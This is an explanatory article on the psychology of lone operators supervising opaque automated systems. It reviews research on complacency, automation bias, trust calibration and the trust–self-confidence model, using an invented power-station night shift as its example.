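# Working alone with an opaque automated system: operator psychology and over-reliance

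## What does it mean to work alone with a system you cannot see into?

Many jobs now consist largely of watching an automated system and stepping in when it fails. Ships' officers, control-room staff and the safety drivers of self-driving cars do this work, many of them alone. A *lone operator* supervises or uses an automated system with no colleague at hand to see the same evidence. An *opaque system* shows its user its outputs but not the reasons or internal states behind them. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have learned a good deal about each condition. The practical worry is that an operator who faces both will come to rely on the system too much.

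In a fictional but ordinary case, one operator works a twelve-hour night shift alone at a small power station. An automatic controller keeps the turbine's lubricating oil at 45 °C by opening and closing a cooling-water valve. A separate diagnostic program rates the health of each pump. Her screens show the oil temperature, its target, a list of alarms and each pump's rating. She cannot see how far open the valve is, or why the program rates pump 2 as healthy. There is a mechanical thermometer on the oil pipe, a few minutes' walk across the yard. If something puzzles her, she can phone an engineer, who is asleep at home and will know only what she reads out to him.

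Calling someone more experienced may help a lone operator less than expected. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote that once a plant runs itself, the person left there has to watch it and, if it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over. But she pointed out that the more experienced person also can't take over without having kept up the relevant knowledge and skill.

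Arrangements like this are common. The Energy Institute's *Minimal staffing and lone working* (2022), guidance from a British professional body, predicts more of them as small battery, wind and solar sites multiply. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), a safety flyer from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, covers 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts since 2009. Twenty of them involved an officer alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, a disabled watch alarm (a device that detects an incapacitated officer), or both. Investigators therefore keep encountering the arrangement, but the figure cannot show how dangerous a sole watch is without a count of uneventful voyages.

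### Kinds of isolation

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, as quoted by the Energy Institute, defines a lone worker as "someone who works by themselves without close or direct supervision". This definition concerns management. For an operator judging a machine, being alone can mean having no second person, having no independent source of information, or spending long hours in solitude. Any one of these can occur without the others.

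Nobody else is looking at the night operator's screens, so nobody will catch what she misses. The Energy Institute describes how this can happen slowly, when only one person sees a piece of critical equipment for weeks and fails to notice a defect because each day's change is so small. It recommends rotating jobs so that someone new sees the equipment. The same guidance acknowledges that working alone also has an advantage, because the operator has no group to go along with and no colleague to whom she can silently leave the problem.

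A source of information is independent if it does not pass through the system under suspicion. The operator can get an independent reading by walking to the thermometer on the pipe, but not by asking a colleague who is reading the same computer display. Bainbridge reported a suggestion, which she called "ironic but sensible," to wire the main readings directly to the display panel and leave only the finer numerical detail to software.

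Solitude depends on working hours and company, and it differs from having nobody to check one's work. The Energy Institute notes that night workers may feel it more sharply because they know most people are at home or asleep, and it warns employers not to expect anyone to sit and monitor instruments for twelve hours. A remote supervisor in a crowded office may have company but nobody else on her task. Two people wintering at an isolated station can check each other's work but may still suffer from confinement. The two problems therefore need different remedies. A friendly call from a manager at three in the morning may ease solitude, but it does not provide a second person to check the instruments.

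### Kinds of opacity

The station's two pieces of software are opaque in different ways. The diagnostic program gives the operator a verdict without reasons. The controller's logic is simple (it opens the valve when the temperature gets too high), but she cannot see how far it has opened the valve to keep the temperature normal.

Bainbridge described two problems. If a computer makes decisions by methods, or at a speed, that the operator cannot follow, an operator who disagrees cannot trace the steps to find where the disagreement begins. A controller that compensates for a fault can also hide it until the fault is beyond control. The operator needs an explanation of the computer's decisions to solve the first problem, but a display of the valve position is enough for the second.

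Bainbridge called the task of monitoring a decision-making computer impossible. Designers install the computer because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can. The person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate for making the decision, it is doubtful that it is adequate for accepting one. As a general rule, her claim is too strong, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A simple thermometer, for example, can show that a sophisticated temperature controller is failing. Her claim holds best where nothing outside the system's own reasoning shows whether the decision was good.

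Opacity also changes what an operator can base trust on. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish *performance* (what the automation does and how reliably), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it). An operator who cannot see the system's reasons loses most of the information about process. If the system's state is hidden too, its record of performance becomes a less reliable guide, because a controller close to its limit looks the same as one well within it.

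### The terms, on one night shift

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting, or holding back from action, on the strength of the system's output or its silence | No alarm has sounded, so she leaves the cooling valve alone |
| Over-reliance | Relying on the system where checking or one's own judgement would have served better | She leaves the valve alone when a short walk would have shown her that the oil was hot |
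| Trust | The attitude that the system will help one reach a goal under uncertainty | She expects the controller to hold the temperature until morning, though it might not |
| Self-confidence | The operator's estimate of their own ability to do the task without the system | She believes that she could hold the temperature by hand |
| Calibration | The match between trust in a system and its reliability | She trusts the controller at steady load, where it rarely fails, and doubts it during start-up, where it often does |
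| Complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant | She used to read the thermometer hourly and has not read it this week, though the sensor is no more reliable than before |
| Automation bias | Using the system's output as a substitute for looking at the other evidence | The program rates pump 2 as healthy, so she does not go and listen to it |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not announce it | A bearing overheats without an alarm, and she overlooks the rising figure on her own screen |
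| Commission error | Following a wrong instruction from the system although other evidence contradicts it | On the program's advice she stops pump 2, although the noise is coming from pump 1 |
| State anxiety | A passing feeling of tension and apprehension, as distinct from an anxious temperament | The oil is getting hotter, the engineer does not answer, and her stomach tightens |

People often confuse trust with reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, using a sequence from social psychology: beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, shortage of time and self-confidence can all come between trust and reliance, so an operator with six alarms on her screen may rely on a controller she distrusts. A study that records only what people did therefore measures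 reliance, not trust. Nobody can observe trust directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers infer it from questionnaires, behaviour or bodily signals, and that newcomers to the field too often write their own questionnaires without validating them.

Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability *overtrust*, and trust that falls short of it *distrust*. They also distinguish *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is high when trust follows the particular function and moment. An operator who trusts the system equally during start-up and steady load has low specificity, and her trust may be well calibrated on average but wrong in both conditions.

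Researchers have sometimes treated complacency as a state of mind. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US incident-reporting scheme, defines it as self-satisfaction that can lead to a lapse of vigilance and rests on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, 2019). Others have tried to measure a complacent disposition with a 20-item questionnaire, but the results conflict. In one experiment that Lee and See report, high scorers caught 53.4% of the automation's failures and low scorers only 18.7%, though more complacent people would be expected to catch fewer. In another, which Gawron reviews, high scorers among 40 undergraduates did worse at monitoring. Defining complacency by how often people check the system avoids this problem, because an observer can count checks.

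Judging whether an operator relies too much on a system requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that on one night in a thousand the temperature sensor fails, and that walking to the thermometer would reveal the fault and prevent £200,000 of damage. The walk then saves £200 a night on average, and an operator who skips it to avoid a ten-minute walk is complacent. If the damage would cost £2,000, the walk saves £2 a night, and skipping it may be sensible. One bad night therefore does not prove over-reliance, although it will look that way in hindsight.

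Some experiments show over-reliance without that ambiguity. Gawron describes a series by Victor Riley in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting a drifting marker, and could hand the sorting to an automatic aid. Use of the aid ran from 35% in normal conditions to 50% under high workload, and did not drop after the aid failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. But the students' figures also mean that at least half of them sorted by hand, so the same experiments show both reluctance to use automation and excessive use.

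The Energy Institute illustrates state anxiety with a story written for training. An operator goes out to open a valve and prevent a flood. The valve sticks, the water rises, and the operator grows anxious, forces the valve with a lever and falls. It was the wrong valve, and it was already open. The Energy Institute attributes what happened to the operator's conviction that this was the valve they had used before, and describes the anxiety as part of the circumstances. Because the story is invented, it is not evidence of whether anxiety strengthens such a conviction or prompts a second look.

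### What "self-correction" can mean

Writers on automation use "self-correction" for actions by different parties. *Self-checking* is the operator's routine of reviewing and correcting her own actions, such as rereading a log entry she has just made. It matters more when she is alone, and the Energy Institute advises lone workers to practise evaluating their own work without a fresh view from a senior colleague or peer.

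An *override* is an operator's correction of something the system did or proposed, such as taking a cooling valve off automatic and setting it by hand. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present through the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In this single anecdote, operators left to themselves relied on the automation less than their managers wanted.

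In *silent correction*, the system compensates for a disturbance, or for its own error, without notifying the operator. For example, a filter clogs, the controller opens the valve wider, and the temperature on the operator's screen stays at 45 °C.

### Where the field comes from

Research on monitoring began before control rooms had computers. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments from 1950, and she concluded from this line of work that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

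In her five-page paper, mainly about chemical and other process plants, Bainbridge asked what work automation leaves to the operator. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The skills for those tasks fade from disuse, and the operator also loses the feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to build up this feel. An operator who has been watching screens and must suddenly act doesn't have that time. She described the monitoring job, for someone without the skill to take over, as "very boring but very responsible". She also argued that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

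In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three problems in how people use automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. The third term gives investigators a reason to look beyond the operator to decisions made by others, such as leaving the valve position off the night operator's screen.

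Lee and See, at the University of Iowa, argued in 2004 that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely. They also observed that trust between people depends partly on reputation and gossip, and that very little research had examined whether such influences carry over to automation. A night operator working alone presumably hears less gossip, so she may not learn that the rating for pump 2 was wrong last month, which a day crew would hear over coffee.

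Later work has refined these ideas more than replaced them. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from three technology-dependent domains to find where Bainbridge's ironies persisted. Captain Moll of the MAIB wrote in its annual report for 2024 that "humans do not make good monitors". The maritime news outlet Riviera (2025) quotes him calling for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role.

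### The missing combination

Few studies examine solitude, opacity and anxiety together. Research on trust usually measures what Kohn and colleagues call the operator-automation dyad, a single operator supervising one or more automated agents. This is a choice about what to measure, and the operator may still have human colleagues. One of their examples is a pilot supervising an autopilot, and an airline pilot has a colleague in the next seat. Laboratory sessions are also short. The 40 undergraduates in the complacency experiment worked for two 40-minute sessions on separate days.

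Anyone who wants to know about the night operator must therefore combine studies of each condition, assuming that effects found separately still hold when the conditions occur together. That assumption may be wrong. For example, an operator with no colleague might check more, knowing that nobody else will, but the same operator might accept whatever the screen shows when tired and worried at four in the morning.

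## Why do operators stop checking a system that is usually right?

People who have an automated aid miss things on their own instruments that they would otherwise catch, even when they know the aid makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report on five studies for NASA's Ames Research Center, includes a direct test of this on people working alone.

In the opening study, Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simplified airliner-flying task. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, with the experimenter at a separate station. The students continuously followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. The 100 map and gauge events were spread over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

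Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for six others its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that their gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, so a miss meant that the student did not respond at all. The aided students also made an average of 3.92 of six possible commission errors. Only one student made none, and nearly a quarter made all six.

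Yet the students with the aid did better overall, as their average scores show:

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct announcement | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| No announcement | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other scores from the total. Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow, so one would expect a nearly perfect score there.)

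The students scored 88.67, hardly better than the 88 they would have scored by following every recommendation from the aid and never looking at a gauge. They correctly handled between five and six of the events on which the aid failed, but they mishandled about five that it had announced correctly.

Whether the aid was worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the aid, the students handled about 11 more ordinary events correctly, but about 6 fewer of the other 12. If an error on one of those 12 does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the students would have been better off without the aid. Skitka's scoring treats all errors as equal, but a power station's owners would not, since a fault that sets off no alarm may well do more harm.

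### What the students thought of the aid

In her discussion, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%. But she also reports that they missed an average of 2.44 events, which would make their accuracy 59%. The 2.44 is probably correct, because the scores with the aid add up to the reported total of 88.67 only with that figure. The 65% matches the commission error rate (3.92 out of six), so Skitka may have put that number in the wrong sentence.

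The other contradiction is about how the students' errors related to their trust in the aid. After the session, Skitka asked the aided students to estimate how often the aid had failed. In her table of correlations, students who estimated more failures made fewer errors. The correlation with the estimated share of wrong instructions was −0.44 for commission errors and −0.35 for omission errors. In the text, however, she writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she calls the picture "somewhat contradictory". She also describes the estimate of failures as a measure of perceived reliability, so she probably reversed the meaning of the scale when writing up. If the table is right, the contradiction disappears, because the students who doubted the aid more also relied on it less.

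Catching the aid's failures may have made these students doubt it, rather than the other way around. A student who never noticed that the aid had missed an event could not count that failure.

The students relied too much on the aid even though, on average, they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. Yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. They gave their estimates at the end, however, and may have thought the aid more reliable earlier on.

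The strongest correlation in Skitka's table, 0.66, was between commission errors and agreement that the aid allowed the student to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. This is consistent with the idea that people stop checking because they feel the job now belongs to the machine. But students who followed the aid for some other reason might also have agreed, because the statement described what they had done.

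### When is a check worth making?

The example of the walk to the thermometer followed a general rule, which is to check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the system has failed, *d* is the chance that the check would catch the failure, *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose the night operator at the power station can spend two minutes listening to pump 2 before she accepts the program's rating of "healthy". The figures in this example are invented. One healthy rating in 1,000 is wrong, listening reveals 80% of the faults, and a missed fault causes an average of 5,000 minutes of repair work. A check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 4 minutes of repair work and takes two minutes, so she should listen.

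Suppose her estimate of the failure rate falls to 0.0003. She now expects a check to save 0.0003 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 1.2 minutes, which is less time than the check takes, so she doesn't check, even though neither the pump nor the program has changed. Her estimate only had to fall below 0.0005 to change her decision, and she may have no reliable way of telling one failure in 1,000 from one in 2,000.

Her estimate could fall this far by luck alone. Even if she listened carefully to the pump on 1,000 separate occasions, she would have about a 45% chance (0.9992 to the power of 1,000) of never hearing a fault. Skitka's students could learn about their aid more easily because it failed every five or six minutes.

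Once she begins to skip checks, a further problem sets in, because every failure she doesn't notice counts as a success in her experience. Suppose that one in ten of the faults she misses comes to light anyway, because the pump breaks down during her shift. The others come out at an overhaul months later, or on somebody else's shift, and she never connects them with the rating. Out of 10,000 healthy ratings, ten are wrong. How many of those ten she learns about depends on how often she checks:

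| How often she listens | Wrong ratings she learns of | Her estimate of the failure rate | What a check seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 8.2 | 0.00082 | 3.3 minutes |
| Half the time | 4.6 | 0.00046 | 1.8 minutes |
| A quarter of the time | 2.8 | 0.00028 | 1.1 minutes |
| Never | 1.0 | 0.00010 | 0.4 minutes |

A check is worth four minutes in every row. But if she checks fewer than about 56% of the ratings, her own experience will make checking look like a waste of time. She will then check less, learn of fewer failures, and become more convinced that it isn't worthwhile. A few busy weeks could start this cycle, and nothing in her experience would correct it until a pump broke down in front of her.

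She mistakenly treats unchecked ratings as correct. If she counted only the ratings she had checked, she would find about eight faults in every 10,000 no matter how rarely she checked, and would keep listening. But that requires a written tally, which is much harder to keep than a general feeling that the program "has been fine". Skitka's task hid failures in a similar way. If a student missed a gauge in the red, the gauge returned to a safe reading after ten seconds and showed no sign that the aid had failed to flag it.

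This cannot be the whole explanation. An operator misled by unnoticed failures should overestimate the system's reliability, but Skitka's students underestimated it. Under the rule, their low opinion of the aid gave them more reason to check, so something else must have kept them from checking.

### Competing demands on attention

The most likely explanation is the other work the students had to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed how much this matters in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Their 40 subjects completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The subjects had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some subjects, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the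 share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, subjects whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than those whose routine varied in reliability. The constant condition included a routine that was steadily poor, so knowing that a system is mediocre may not be enough to keep operators watching it closely. People seem to get used to a system's performance, whether good or bad, and pay attention again when it changes.

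Parasuraman and colleagues also had people do the monitoring task by itself. Detection was very efficient, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So people stop checking a reliable system when they also have something else to look at, not because of its reliability alone.

This result is consistent with the checking rule, which weighs the benefit of a check against whatever the operator gives up to make it. An operator with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by glancing at a gauge, so the glance is worth making even if failures are very rare. If she is chasing a target with a joystick, she tracks it badly for a moment when she glances away. She sees that error immediately but may never see the benefit of the glance.

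Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, draw on findings of this kind to argue that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention and the operator gives the manual tasks priority. In their view, automation bias, which other researchers had treated as a special case of biased decision-making, depends on similar processes of attention. They report that both effects occur in experts and novices, and that simple practice does not remove complacency. They also write that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That seems too strong if it means that training has no effect, since explicit training about these errors reduced commission errors in Skitka's later study of pairs and single students.

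One of Skitka's results fits the attention account badly. If her aided students had looked at the gauges less in order to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided students, but they did not. Both groups also rated the task equally difficult and reported equal effort. Perhaps both were already tracking about as well as they could, or perhaps the aided students spent the time reading the aid's announcements, which filled a quarter of the screen. Skitka recorded button presses but not where the students were looking, so the study cannot settle this.

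Aviation incident reports also provide some support from outside the laboratory. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1986 and 1992. The major problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task and less often because of over-reliance on automation. But the two reasons are hard to separate. A pilot may let another task take over because the automation seems to be working well, and pilots reporting their own incidents may find it easier to admit to being busy than to relying too much on automation. Gawron's example of distraction is the Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami in December 1972, which happened even though there were several people in the cockpit.

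Competing tasks and unnoticed failures probably work together. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer simulation that uses a network of simple units whose connections change strength with experience. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effects of changing reliability and task complexity, and what happens when the operator gets manual control back from time to time. A program has no attitude of self-satisfaction, so these patterns can arise without one, but people may still produce them by a different mechanism.

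A night operator on a twelve-hour shift could fail to check during start-up because she is too busy, and again at steady load because watching is so dull. The experiments described here test the first possibility but provide little evidence about the second. The subjects who did nothing but monitor were very good at it, which on the attention account suggests that an operator with few other tasks at three in the morning might also monitor well. But their sessions lasted 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watching a source where very little happens.

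### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Several researchers object to describing operators who stop checking automation as "complacent", and their objections have some merit.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that you can't call an operator complacent without first working out how often a perfect operator would have checked. Someone watching many instruments has to divide her attention between them, and even if she divides it as well as possible, she will sometimes be looking at one when another fails. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator," they wrote, as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

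The invented figures for pump 2 support them. If one healthy rating in 1,000 is wrong, the best policy is to listen every time, and an operator who does so will still fail to hear two faults in ten. If the true rate is three in 10,000, the best policy is never to listen, and an operator who follows it will miss every fault that isn't obvious without listening. An investigator would be wrong to attribute any of these misses to complacency.

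By this standard, the experiments prove less than the papers' wording suggests. Skitka did not specify how much a missed gauge or a wobble in the tracking should count, so there is no optimum to compare her students with. She did show that the aid caused extra misses, because students without it caught nearly all of the same events. The commission errors are harder to excuse, because the aid had just drawn the student's attention to a particular gauge or marker, the student knew that the gauges and map were always right, and a glance would have shown whether the aid was right. But Skitka notes that people may either act without looking for other evidence or see the evidence and discount it in favour of the aid. Only the first is a failure to check, so telling people to check more would not help with the second.

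Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

The first two charges are easiest to see in accident reports. An investigator concludes that an officer missed a reading because he was complacent, but her only evidence of complacency is the missed reading. Calling him complacent blames him without explaining the error. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

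The reliability experiments largely do what critics of the complacency concept asked for. Parasuraman and colleagues counted detected malfunctions, and if people had kept missing them when monitoring was their only task, that would have been evidence against the attention account. The charge that nothing could refute the idea therefore applies to complacency as a diagnosis made after an accident, but not to complacency as a measured pattern of behaviour with specified causes. Because the same word is used for both, readers of an accident report may well assume that the laboratory research supports the diagnosis.

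In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker, Hollnagel and their colleague David Woods. They accused their critics of factual and conceptual errors, and argued that situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust are testable and useful for predicting performance. They did not include complacency among these concepts. Their defence may also apply to it, but that would need a separate argument.

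The dispute has since revived. In *Ergonomics & Human factors*, a commentary on what they call the "fade of a discipline", De Winter and Eisma (2024) cited the 2004 critique as evidence that the field relies on invalid concepts. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) responds that De Winter and Eisma were cherry-picking, and that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the critique. It treats the 2004 paper as an attack on situation awareness, but that paper's main example was complacency, and "debunked" is too strong a word for what the reply achieved on that subject.

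In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) widen the critics' argument, objecting that human factors treats people as unreliable components whose variability engineers must reduce. They distinguish *work-as-imagined*, the job as managers and designers picture it, from *work-as-done*, and argue that systems function largely because people adjust their work to fill the gap. In one of their examples, operating theatre staff went through an elaborate set-up before each heart operation to make a new monitoring display usable. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen.

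A rule that the night operator must read the thermometer every hour is work-as-imagined. If she reads it often during start-up, when the controller often fails, and rarely at steady load, she is breaking the rule but may be using her time better than if she followed it. Calling that complacency would be a mistake. But she can adjust sensibly only if her experience is a fair guide to how the system behaves. Her experience with pump 2 was not, so giving up a useful check would have felt the same to her as giving up a useless one.

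## How does an operator judge a system whose reasoning is hidden?

An operator who cannot follow a system's reasoning can still watch how well it performs and compare that with how well she thinks she would do herself. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray built a model on this comparison, in which operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand, and to take over when it doesn't.

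### The pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe one of the experiments. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

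Lee reports four experiments with the plant in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). He found that a fault affected trust over several trials. He then modelled how much operators used the three automatic controllers, based on their trust, self-confidence and individual bias. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use, and it still worked when he introduced different faults. Operators also monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it.

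Those percentages overstate how much the comparison between trust and self-confidence explains. Gao and Lee (2006) point out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that operators' use of the automatic controllers also depended on their previous use of them and on individual bias. If an operator has left a pump on automatic for ten trials, habit alone is a good guide to what they will do on the eleventh.

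Operators also seem to have had a stronger habit of staying in manual control than in automatic control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances affected their ability to control the plant by hand, very few switched to automatic control, and some kept manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. Switching took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort does not explain this. Perhaps the operators' self-confidence did not fall when it should have, or perhaps people need a stronger reason to give up control than to take it.

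Results from this kind of plant do not always replicate. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that trust in a machine developed from faith, then dependability, and lastly predictability. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the same procedure with undergraduates, faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This failed replication concerns how trust develops and did not test the comparison between trust and self-confidence.

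### How the comparison works over time

In Gao and Lee's mathematical version of the model, the operator's preference for automatic control is her trust minus her self-confidence. She switches to automatic when this preference rises above a threshold, and to manual when it falls equally far below zero. In between, she leaves the controls as they are. Her trust changes gradually because at each step it combines her previous trust with her latest belief about what the automation can do.

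Suppose the night operator's trust in the oil controller is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her confidence in working the valve by hand stays at 0.7. Then a fault lowers her belief in the controller's ability to 0.2. With the values Gao and Lee chose (an equal mixture of old and new, and a threshold of 0.27), and ignoring random variation, her trust falls to 0.6 and then to 0.4, and she takes over at the second step. If the controller recovers completely and she can see that it has, her trust rises to 0.7, 0.85, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.98, and she hands back control only at the fifth step.

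The operator may not be able to see that the oil controller has recovered. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose ability the operator can observe at any time from automation whose ability she can observe only while using it. If the controller is the second kind, then while she works the valve by hand, she gets no evidence that the repair succeeded.

The calculation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in a later pasteurisation experiment with 24 people. But Gao and Lee chose some of its values by searching for a good fit to the same data, so this result is weaker support than a prediction made in advance would be.

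### When reliance and trust come apart

In the plant, operators decided whether to control a pump themselves or leave it to the automation. Many opaque systems only give advice, and the operator decides whether to follow it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on a task of this kind.

Eighty students acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting products according to the length of bars on a screen. They worked alone first, then with an aid that recommended "pass" or "sort out". Half had an aid that was more accurate than they were, and the rest had one that was less accurate. In each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right. The figures below are approximate percentages of correct decisions, calculated from the paper's sensitivity scores on the assumption that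 students favoured neither answer.

| Aid | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 90% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| Less accurate | 70% | 81% | 79% | 79% |

According to the model, students with the poor aid should have ignored it, because they trusted it much less than they trusted themselves (2.5 against 3.5 on a five-point scale). They relied on it anyway and did worse than they had alone. Students with the good aid relied on it too little, and without feedback they did not improve significantly.

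Self-confidence after training did not predict later reliance, but trust did so modestly, with a correlation of 0.31. This correlation may exaggerate the effect of trust, because Wiczorek and Meyer calculated it across both groups. Students with the better aid trusted it more and relied on it more, so some of the correlation could come from the difference between the aids.

Trust and reliance differed more clearly in their response to feedback. Among students with the good aid, the reliance score was twice as high with feedback as without it (1.2 against 0.6), while trust was almost the same (3.4 against 3.3). According to the paper's abstract, feedback also increased trust, but the analysis showed no such effect.

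Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the aid as a teammate. People may feel obliged to take some of a teammate's advice even when it is poor, and to contribute something themselves even when the teammate is better. That would explain why the students overused one aid and underused the other, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

The model may fit the decision to switch automation on better than the decision to follow its advice. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, draws a similar distinction between automation that is always present and automation that a person can choose to use. In her experiments on the second kind, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. But she concludes from her review of the wider literature that trust and dependence on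 automation are too weakly correlated for researchers to use one as a measure of the other.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found an even odder separation. They asked people online whether a pattern contained more blue or more orange squares, with the colors split 51 to 49. Each person answered, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for 40 people and fell from 100% to 50% for another 40.

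Average trust and self-confidence did not change significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer more often as it improved, and less often as it got worse. The evidence for this is the difference between the two groups' trends, since neither trend was statistically significant by itself. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were correct, which raises the question of how their behaviour could follow the aid's accuracy when their trust in it did not.

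### What a disagreement tells the operator

One possible answer comes from working out what a disagreement means. Suppose that a task has two possible answers. The system is right with probability *r*, the operator is right with probability *s*, and their errors are independent. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The probability that the system is right and the operator wrong is *r*(1 − *s*), and the probability of the reverse is *s*(1 − *r*). When they disagree, therefore, the probability that the system is right is

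*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)]

This is more than half whenever *r* is greater than *s*. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the operator should follow either the system or her own judgment, whichever is usually more accurate. Lee and Moray's model then describes sensible behaviour, as long as the operator's trust is a good estimate of *r* and her self-confidence is a good estimate of *s*.

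For a system that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Operator's accuracy | Chance that the system is right in a disagreement | Chance that the operator is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 68% | 32% |
| 80% | 83% | 17% |
| 70% | 89% | 11% |
| 60% | 93% | 7% |

A system with 95% accuracy is much less reliable in cases where a competent operator disagrees with it. Suppose a diagnostic program with this accuracy rates pump 2 as healthy, but the night operator has listened to the pump and thinks it is failing. If she is right 90% of the time, there is about a one in three chance that the pump is failing. She should stop it if running a faulty pump does more than about twice as much harm as stopping a healthy one.

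Once she has listened to the pump and disagrees with the program, the chance that the program is wrong rises from 5% to 32%, so a further check is also much more useful than usual.

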